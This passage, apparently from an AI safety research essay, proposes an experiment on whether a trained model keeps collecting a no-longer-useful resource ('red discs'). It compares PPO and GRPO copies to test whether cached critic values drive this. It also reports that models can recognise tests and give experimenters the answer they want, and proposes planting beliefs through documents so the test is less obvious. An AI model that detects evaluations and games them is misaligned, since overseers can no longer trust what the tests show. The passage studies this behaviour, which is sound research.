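The red discs would show the model's general tendency to collect things. Testing a copy of the model from before the training would show whether the attraction came from reinforcement or from human writing. The model might also take a few discs in case the announcement was wrong. The developers could check for this by offering the tool at the very end of a task, when discs would be useless either way.

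A harder problem is that a model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues describe models that inferred which answer an experimenter wanted and gave it. To avoid this, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through documents instead of instructions. The same method could teach a model that the discs were no longer useful while making the later test less obvious.

The test could also help show whether cached values matter. Developers could train one copy with PPO, using a low λ so that getting a disc counted as progress in itself, and another with GRPO. They would train both on the same tasks until they performed equally well. If the PPO copy then used the new tool more than the GRPO copy, the critic's stored values would be the most likely reason.
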